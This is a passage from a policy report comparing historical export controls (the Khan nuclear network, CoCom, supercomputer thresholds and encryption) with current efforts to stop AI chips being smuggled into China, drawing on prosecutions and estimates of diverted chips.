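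A flow-forming machine isn't especially designed for making bomb material, so it fell outside these lists. The discoveries in Iraq led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to add a dual-use list in 1992. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) explains that the buyer has to state where a listed item will go and what it is for, and promise not to put it to a forbidden use. The exporting government then refuses the sale if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Members tell each other about refusals, so that a buyer turned down in one country can't simply try the next. But the group can't enforce its rules, and each government makes its own judgement. Blackford adds that suppliers have few ways to check what happens to a dual-use item after the sale.

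Any control list also leaves some goods out, and catch-all controls are meant to cover those. The United States introduced them for weapons-related exports in the early 1990s, and the European Union adopted a common version in 1994. In May 2004, after the Khan revelations, the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that all its members should have catch-all controls. It also told them to watch for goods with specifications just below the level that requires a licence.

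A catch-all control might not have stopped the SCOPE shipments, because the network deliberately kept its suppliers ignorant. Such a control is probably useful mainly because it lets a government that has intelligence about an unlisted shipment stop it lawfully.

Export controls also had geographical gaps. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Dubai's free trade zone had few meaningful checks. Membership of the group did not guarantee effective controls either. South Africa and Turkey were both members while workshops there were filling Libya's order. Albright and Hinderstein note that, because both governments were members, companies in the two countries could import from other members with hardly any check on the end use. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw helping non-state groups obtain weapons of mass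 destruction and to maintain effective export controls. Many developing countries felt that such duties should have come from a negotiated treaty.

Pakistan passed a new export law in September 2004 with prison terms of up to 14 years. Its old rules had exempted agencies under the defence ministry, but Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* found no sign that Khan had needed the exemption. An aide to Pakistan's president said that Khan had "a complete blank check". Resolution 1540 can oblige a country to have an export law, but officials may not apply it to a national hero.

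### Why Libya enriched nothing

Libya reported that it never produced any enriched uranium, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict this. The simplest explanation is that Libya lacked rotors for its P2 centrifuges. By the end of 2003 it had received tens of thousands of P2 components, including casings and flanges, which are easier to make, but no rotating parts. A South African firm had tried to make the rotors from maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, and failed.

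That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 20 P1 machines that arrived in 1997 were complete, and Libya still did not run one successfully until October 2000. It then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had finished none of them when it moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. In January 2004, inspectors found the P2 parts and the machine tools for the workshop all still in their boxes. Libya also had drawings for a nuclear weapon, but said it had done nothing with them.

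Pakistan started with the same family of designs and succeeded. According to *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013), it had engineers experienced in centrifuges but still took about ten years to build a plant that could produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. All six cascades in its first plant failed within six months. According to the Washington Institute, China gave Khan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in the early 1980s. No export control could have stopped that, because the supplier was the government that would have had to refuse the licence.

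Iran falls between the two. It began its programme in 1985, had Khan's designs by about 1987 and received some 500 old P1s in the mid-1990s, but did not build its first plant until the early 2000s. It kept learning, and by early 2025 the advanced centrifuges enriching uranium at its declared sites outnumbered those of its original model, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*. This supports Braun and Chyba's view that customers can outgrow their suppliers, although Iran took far longer than a buyer of finished equipment would hope.

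Tacit knowledge explains much of the difference between these countries, and Montgomery thought Khan's customers lacked it. Building centrifuges takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. In an early British model, the rotor stood on a pin whose rounded end turned in a small cup, and the two had to match within seven microns, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair. The British programme had its rotating parts made by the government's ordnance factories, which had the best machine tools in the country and people who knew how to use them.

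Countries without such a workforce made mistakes that no blueprint would have covered. Iraqi technicians left windows open, and sand blew into the machines meant to make rotors. Iranian technicians tracked mud into the plant and handled components with bare hands, which left corrosive residue on the metal. Albright and colleagues found that computer-controlled machine tools, which spread in the 1980s, did not solve such problems.

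People can carry this knowledge, which is why Schaab was so valuable to Iraq. For the same reason, Khan's network offered Libya training and continuing technical help. But somebody has to organise the people once they are trained. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists institutions that can manage a large construction project among the requirements for a bomb, alongside physicists and uranium. Libya reorganised the bodies in charge of its nuclear programme several times between 1986 and 2003, and later told the IAEA that it had lost many of its records because of the changes.

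### Did the controls buy time?

Kemp argues in his study of centrifuge history that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without imports, but he accepts that organisation matters. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he named Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. For other countries, he thinks, the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. By his account, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, it would fit in a school cafeteria, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

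Kemp's evidence includes the history of 21 programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Government analysts had reached similar conclusions before him. In a study published online by the National Security Archive (2022), they sorted countries by technical skill and industrial activity, and judged that those without a weapons programme could feasibly enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant.

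Albright and colleagues strongly disagree. Responding to an earlier paper by Kemp, they argue that simple centrifuges would increase a country's need for foreign goods, because each machine does so little. If a bomb's worth of uranium takes 5,000 SWU, then the number of machines needed to make one a year is:

N = 5,000 ÷ s

where s is the yearly output of one machine in SWU. A centrifuge like the Soviet models of the 1950s produces about 0.5, so the plant needs 10,000 of them, and with the safety system that Pakistan and Iran used it also needs 30,000 fast-acting valves. With machines that produce 5 SWU, it needs 1,000 centrifuges and 3,000 valves. Albright and colleagues also point out that every centrifuge programme they surveyed in a developing country bought goods abroad.

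The two sides read some of the same cases differently. The MIT News interviewer lists Sweden among the countries that, by Kemp's account, developed centrifuge technology independently. Albright and colleagues write that Sweden worked on it from 1969 to 1979 without producing a functioning prototype. They estimate that a country starting from nothing needs about ten years to get a first plant working, while Kemp gives an average of two years for simple domestic machines. Part of that gap probably arises because Kemp counts the time to a working centrifuge, while they count the time to a plant that makes a bomb's worth of uranium every year, which takes much more work.

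Foreign purchases are also weaker evidence of dependence than they look. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that countries sometimes imported items they could have made themselves, because imports were cheaper, quicker and more reliable. Kemp makes the stronger case about what a determined and well-organised state could do, and Albright and colleagues about what states have actually done.

Libya is the clearest example of a delay. The UN embargo of 1992 stopped it from carrying out its agreement with Khan, and much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Deliveries didn't resume until 1997. Libya might have wasted those five years anyway, given how it used the machines it got later. Iran's slow progress is harder to attribute, because Iran hesitated to take everything Khan offered in 1987, which Albright and colleagues think contributed significantly to its delays.

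Blackford suggests looking at what buyers would have done without controls. The established suppliers have not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. If they had still been willing to sell one, Iran and Libya might never have needed Khan. On that view, the controls forced them to buy in pieces, which took years to assemble. That seems right, and it is a fair case that controls delay nuclear programmes, but Pakistan still built nuclear weapons, which shows that controls fall well short of preventing them.

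Buying abroad also made the programmes easier to watch. The BBC China seizure was possible only because Libya needed goods from abroad. Kemp warns that centrifuge programmes are extremely hard to detect, and one that imports nothing leaves even less evidence for foreign intelligence services to find. Export controls strict enough to push a capable state into making everything at home could therefore leave the governments that impose them with much less warning.

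### What carries over to AI chips

These methods of concealment apply to chips almost unchanged. A chip broker can use a trading company, a false end user and a port with few checks, as Tahir did. Meranti Cloud, the invented buyer from earlier, would need much the same paperwork as SCOPE's customer in Dubai. Chip controls also share the weakness of relying on the seller to become suspicious.

Nuclear export officials mostly struggled to recognise the product, while the difficulty with AI chips is recognising the wrong customer. Nuclear experts who looked at SCOPE's parts couldn't tell what they were, but anyone who opens a server can read the model number on an H100. However, thousands of companies have a legitimate use for a few hundred AI chips, and few people have one for 2,208 centrifuge casings.

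Chips are also much easier for the buyer to use. Libya had complete centrifuges for three years before it could run one, whereas an AI server arrives as a finished machine. Training a large model on thousands of chips takes skill, but China already has engineers who can do it. Libya's failure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to smuggled chips, though it is probably a better guide to chipmaking equipment, which a company can own for years without learning to use well.

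The nuclear case is even less reassuring about model weights. The IAEA was alarmed to find much of the network's design information in electronic form, which made it easy to spread. But someone who copies a centrifuge design still has to spend years building the machines and enriching uranium, whereas a copy of a model's weights is already the finished product.

The NPT also requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In Libya, the agency interviewed scientists, checked shipping records and traced specks of enriched uranium on the equipment to a foreign source, with the help of parts that Pakistan supplied for comparison. But Iran and Libya both secretly bought centrifuges while under inspection, and Libya gave the agency full access only after deciding to abandon its programme. For AI chips, no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right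 to count those in a Chinese data centre, so once a chip has left the seller, the United States has to rely on intelligence, trade records and whatever the customer or the host government agrees to show it.

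## What happened to controls on machine tools, computers and encryption?

While nuclear exporters were drawing up lists of centrifuge parts, the United States and its allies ran a much broader system of export controls against the Soviet bloc. It covered industrial goods such as machine tools and computers, which, like AI chips, have many civilian buyers.

### One objection could stop a sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan. No treaty established it, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, doubts that the founders ever wrote their agreement down. Members kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with possible military uses, and they argued mostly about the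 industrial list.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country had to ask its own government for an exception. If the government agreed, it took the request to CoCom, where every member had to approve it. In 1977 CoCom handled 1,087 requests and refused 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The veto may have prevented more sales than those 31, because companies had little reason to spend months on a hopeless application.

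The bigger weakness was that CoCom couldn't veto a sale it never heard about. According to a declassified CIA assessment, its greatest limitation might be that it relied on exporters to report their own sales. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) gives an example from 1976, when the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because a French firm was already selling similar machines there. CoCom still turned the Americans down, because France had never asked for permission and wouldn't admit to the sales, but the Soviet Union got its presses anyway.

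### Nine axes, declared as two

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules also involved machine tools. A numerically controlled milling machine cuts metal under computer control, and its axes are the separate directions in which it can move the cutter or the workpiece. A machine with many axes can cut the curved blades of a ship's propeller very smoothly, which makes the propeller quieter. CoCom barred sales of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc.

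According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union learned from the spy John Walker that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in the manufacturers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out what each supplied. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, sold four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. They were two storeys high and could shape propellers nine metres across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, provided the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing propellers. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, each with five axes, in 1983.

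The companies disguised the exports mostly through paperwork. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for simpler machinery. Wrubel notes that the TDP 70/110 didn't appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, but no Japanese inspector questioned the application. The veto didn't apply, because a two-axis machine didn't need an exception.

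The Soviet Union doesn't seem to have paid extra for machines sold in breach of the controls either. It bought four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million, or $4.35 million each, and Wrubel puts the normal value of such a machine at $4 million to $5 million.

Western governments were slow to find out. The first two machines were in place by December 1983, but American intelligence first learned of the purchases in 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account. Japan rejected the allegations twice that year, the second time using information from Toshiba, and admitted the breach only in mid-1987. King's College London also mentions a different account, in which an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom.

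A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported a fine of about $15,700 and suspended prison sentences. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so the charges covered only parts and software sent later. A one-year ban on exports to communist countries cost the company far more, an estimated $100 million or more.

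Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped Soviet submarines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* reported a secret American assessment that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up the loss. Hideo Aoki, a Japanese defence critic, replied that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before the machines arrived. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar pointed to other improvements, such as mounting engines so that they transmitted less vibration. He thought it highly unlikely that the machines had quietened the newest submarines, which were in the water by mid-1984, a few months before technicians finished testing the machines. But he expected the machines to help the Soviet Union make good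 propellers faster and more cheaply in future.

The dates make it hard to attribute the estimated seven to ten years to this one sale, and Toshiba may not have been the first supplier. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that the company said its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union, while American government sources insisted that the submarines became silent only after Toshiba's sale. Norwegian police reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

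If the police were right, CoCom's controls were no longer keeping these tools out of the Soviet Union by the late 1970s, though they may have delayed the tools' arrival until then. The controls added little to the price in the Toshiba sale, and they gave Western governments no information about the machines for more than two years after they were installed.

### A committee without a veto

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Cold War ended. In 1996 the United States and 32 other countries, including Russia, replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but none can stop another's sale.

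Wassenaar members still decide by consensus what goes on the lists, so any one of them, including Russia, can prevent a new item from being controlled. Under CoCom, a single objection stopped a sale. *Revising export control lists* (2018) points out that companies, regulators and other states all interpret the lists differently. Since 1996, Wassenaar has given its members some visibility of what the others are selling, but denying a buyer those goods depends on national governments choosing the same policy.

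### Supercomputers under CoCom

CoCom's controls on the most powerful computers seem to have worked much better than those on machine tools. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, called the computer controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a country of concern had covertly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War.

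Supercomputers suited this kind of control because only a handful of American and Japanese companies made them, they cost tens of millions of dollars, and few customers needed one. The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports of the ten or so most powerful models. Licences could require round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who used the machine, and checks of its activity records, so the governments could also partly monitor how exported computers were used.

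That is good evidence of denial, but it doesn't show how many years the controls set Soviet computing back. Goodman and colleagues offer a judgement rather than a measurement, and Soviet industry had many other problems. The controls also had gaps. According to Wrubel, the Soviet RIAD mainframe was a copy of IBM's 360 and 370 series. After President Carter blocked the sale of an American Sperry-Univac computer to the Soviet news agency Tass in 1978, a French firm eventually won the contract. *The Toshiba Case* describes strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba had also been sending microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied this.

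Smaller computers soon became impossible to control. Factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and the US Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985. Controls seem to have kept supercomputers out of the targeted countries until about the end of the Cold War.

### A threshold that doubled every 13 months

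Once ordinary computers were free of export controls, officials needed a way to distinguish them from supercomputers. From 1991 they used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure based mainly on a machine's calculating speed and the length of the numbers it handled. The figures below come from Goodman and colleagues and from reports by GAO, the US congressional auditing office now called the Government Accountability Office.

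| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, as defined by the United States and Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Licences for about 50 countries, including China and Russia |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000, up from 85,000 | Countries such as China, India and Russia |

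The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in under eleven years, equivalent to doubling about every 13 months. The comparison is rough because the early figures defined a supercomputer, while the later ones set a licence requirement.

Goodman and colleagues tried to work out where the line should go. The lower limit, L, is the power of the best computer that governments can't realistically control, because too many people make and sell it, or because the countries of concern already have it. The upper limit, U, is the least computing power needed for the next important military use above L. A threshold T makes sense only if:

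L ≤ T < U

If officials set T below L, they are trying to control something that anyone can buy, and if they set it above U, they are failing to restrict a military use they could have.

In mid-1995 they put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and found two groups of military uses, starting at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. A threshold could fit between L and these uses, but they expected L to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The computing power needed for a given task doesn't rise over time, and it often falls as programmers find better methods. Controls could therefore delay the first group of uses by about two years and the second by a few years more.

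The study formed much of the basis for the 1996 rules on computer exports, according to the Georgia Institute of Technology page *Building on the Basics* (1995). Those rules let exporters decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, which soon caused problems. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in 1997 several high-performance computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the government before such sales.

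### Clusters of ordinary machines

Goodman and colleagues had warned that the whole system could collapse if manufacturers moved from building single powerful machines to selling ordinary parts that customers could combine. They gave this possibility little weight in their calculations, but it happened within a few years.

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network. Software divides a problem among them, and they exchange results as they work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. An advisory committee had told the Commerce Department about this in May 1999, more than a year before the government set its threshold at 28,000 MTOPS.

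Buyers could build a powerful system by linking computers that needed no licence. In late 2000 one such computer, with four of the newest processors, was about to reach 24,000 MTOPS. Three of them would have a combined rating of 72,000. A cluster delivers less than its combined rating because the machines lose time passing data to each other, but even if it lost two-thirds of its power, nine computers would be enough to reach 72,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers.

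Livermore thought clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The extra work mattered less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. One Indian centre on the US Entity List was already advertising its own cluster design.

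Some problems can't be divided among the computers in a cluster, and some military uses need answers faster than a cluster can provide them. These still required a specialised machine with very fast access to memory. Only a few manufacturers, such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, made such machines, and industry experts put the market at about 300 a year. Most supercomputers had become a substitutable input, but these few were still essential for those tasks.

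GAO concluded that the controls were "ineffective" because they couldn't prevent countries of concern from linking uncontrolled computers. GAO was right if the controls are judged by whether they denied those countries computing power. It had weaker evidence on how much the linked computers contributed to any country's weapons. The president's report defending the August 2000 threshold discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses below it, and nobody in government had worked out which countries could exploit those uses. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had judged the controls less harshly, as "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it hard to name a use that was vital to security, that a rival could carry out, and that required computers governments could still control.

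By the late 1990s, the controls no longer denied most users anything. They still required a little more equipment and labour, and probably caused some delay for the few tasks that needed specialised machines. They also gave the government little visibility. Manufacturers had to record who received their larger computers, but GAO's *Export Controls* found the information they reported incomplete.

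### Changing the measure

Clustering was only one problem with MTOPS. It also left out how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory and how well its processors were connected, so two machines with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two. TPP also leaves out memory speed.

GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing or replacing the system. Officials could count processors, but experts didn't agree on what a processor was. They could rate each computer at the most powerful configuration its owner might later install, but owners could still link several computers together. They could control the networking equipment that joined clusters, but factories in many countries made it. Remote monitoring needed the buyer's cooperation and couldn't reveal how the computer was being used. Meanwhile, the government kept raising the threshold, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002)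 called for more thorough analysis to justify the jump to 190,000.

In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, or APP:

APP = Σ (W × R)

For each processor, R is its peak rate of 64-bit calculations, in trillions per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers. A machine with 100 processors, each performing 10 billion calculations a second, has an APP of 0.9 if they are vector processors and 0.3 if they are not. The new threshold for countries such as China was 0.75, so only the vector machine needed a licence.

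The new formula improved on the old one by giving more weight to the computers that were hardest to replace. It still rated each machine as sold, so it couldn't account for what the customer connected to it later.

AI chip controls avoid part of this problem because they cover chips as well as finished computers, so every H100 in a cluster has to come from a controlled supply. Buyers can still use weaker chips. Four chips rated just under the limit of 4,800 TPP together have more raw computing power than one H100, though a further limit on performance relative to chip size removes some of these chips from the market. The performance lost in linking chips also matters more to an AI developer, who needs tens of thousands of them, than it did to a weapons designer in 2000, who might have needed a dozen computers. It matters most when the chips are at different sites.

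### Source code in a book

Unlike a computer cluster, encryption software can be sent entirely over a network. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The strength of a good system depends on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a group of ordinary computers could search in hours by the late 1990s. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

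The United States classed strong encryption as a munition until late 1996, when President Clinton moved most of it to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used keys of about 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text from which a computer builds the working program, as a book. The export rules didn't restrict books. In 1997 PGP's developers printed the code of a later version, and volunteers in Europe scanned more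 than 6,000 pages of it and rebuilt the program, all without breaking American law.

Two academics went to court to challenge the different treatment of code on paper and code on disk. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because the government required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for students. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but needed a licence to export the same text in electronic form. In April 2000 another appeals court held that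 the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the controls were lawful, so neither case settled how far a government may restrict the export of code.

The Commerce Department had already dropped most of its controls on encryption. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

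Almost as soon as PGP appeared, anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it despite the export controls on encryption. The controls were better at keeping it from people who weren't looking for it. For most of the 1990s, ordinary foreign users of American browsers had weak encryption by default, and that delay mattered if the aim was to read a large amount of ordinary traffic. The controls also put American companies at a disadvantage, because their foreign competitors were free to sell stronger encryption.

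The 2000 rules let anyone post publicly available source code online without waiting for permission. The only remaining requirement was to send the government a copy or the web address. The United States had stopped trying to block the spread of this kind of code and now sought only to know what was being published.

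## How do banned AI chips reach China, and how many?

AI servers have to be bought and physically shipped, unlike encryption code, which could leave the United States in a book. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan allege that several groups smuggled servers into China, usually by selling them to an Asian company that posed as the final user and then sent them on. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed attempt to count the chips. It estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that.

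### What each seller has to check

Nvidia supplies chips to server makers such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company. Server makers may sell to users directly or through distributors and resellers. US rules apply to each of these sales, so every seller has to check the destination, the buyer and its parent company, and watch for signs that the servers will go on to China.

Most of this information comes from the buyer. Suppose Meranti Cloud, the invented firm in Kuala Lumpur, had ordered its 128 servers in 2025, when BIS enforced no licence requirement for Malaysia. If Meranti had no Chinese parent and no record of wrongdoing, the server maker, the distributor and the reseller could have lawfully handled the order without a licence. The first illegal sale would have been Meranti's, when it shipped the servers to Shenzhen.

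Large orders attract more attention. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) describes a document in which Taiwanese prosecutors wrote that company staff must visit the customer before a sale of more than eight high-end servers. But a visit doesn't always help. Epoch AI quotes a press report about a broker, "William", whose $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as allegedly diverted.

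### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The largest criminal case so far became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Two of the defendants, Liaw and Chang, directed executives at a South-East Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The defendants and those executives produced false records to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff. Many of the servers went from American assembly lines through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before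 they went on to China.

Company-1 allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that press reports often give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers ended up in China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth did. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's count for this case, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, which is a lot to move in about three weeks.

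The buyer also had to get through inspections. Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the US Commerce Department later did its own inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already sent to China. Before the government's visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies, and surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. An inspector who only counted machines and read serial numbers could miss such dummies, so inspectors would need to switch the machines on to detect them.

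Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, or Chang, who is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says its current senior leaders knew nothing about the scheme.

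Prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case on 8 December 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They accuse him of paying for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers, and of arranging the servers' shipment to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that Shao allegedly placed orders through his own companies to hide the real buyers, and that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is also a fugitive.

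### Fifty thousand chips missing from the count

American investigators began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They carried out an in-person check in Singapore with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says its business is lawful.

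The suspicion rests largely on a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 aren't necessarily in China, since some could have been in transit or in unopened boxes. Epoch AI therefore allows for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

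Megaspeed's ownership matters too, because a Chinese parent company would have triggered the licence requirement wherever the chips went. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Those ties are unconfirmed, and a seller would need to know who controls the company before it could apply the rule.

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. He also said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to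 The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Prosecutors charged Shao five days after the hearing.

Huang argued that Nvidia could hardly control what its "customer's customer's customer" did (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That fairly describes a chip that passes through several resellers, but it fits Megaspeed less well, because the reporting that Epoch AI relies on suggests that the company bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. Huang has also acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which was a conflict of interest when the export rules depended on Nvidia to judge its customers.

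### A hundred and thirty servers, and some smaller orders

In August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to AP. One worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants. Prosecutors allege that the group set up a company in Japan and used fake websites and false information to get around the controls.

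They say that 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. The shipment through Japan was just small enough to avoid the on-site check for orders of more than eight servers, though that may be a coincidence. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the 74 that reached China contained 592 chips. Company-1 allegedly received more than a hundred times as many chips.

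The Taiwanese authorities stopped 43 per cent of the servers in this case, but that figure is a poor guide to smuggling in general, because investigators know the failure rate only for schemes they have found. They have found many others in the past two years. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case from March 2026, an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and ship them through Thailand. Constantin mentions a Californian whom prosecutors charged in the autumn with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

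Some buyers want only a handful of chips. Using Chinese government records, C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers without the usual credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model but probably enough to run several copies of a large open-weight model. A government worried about weapons research may care as much about who has the chips as about how many there are.

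C4ADS also used trade data to trace 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each. It would take more than 9,000 shipments of that size to match what Company-1 allegedly bought.

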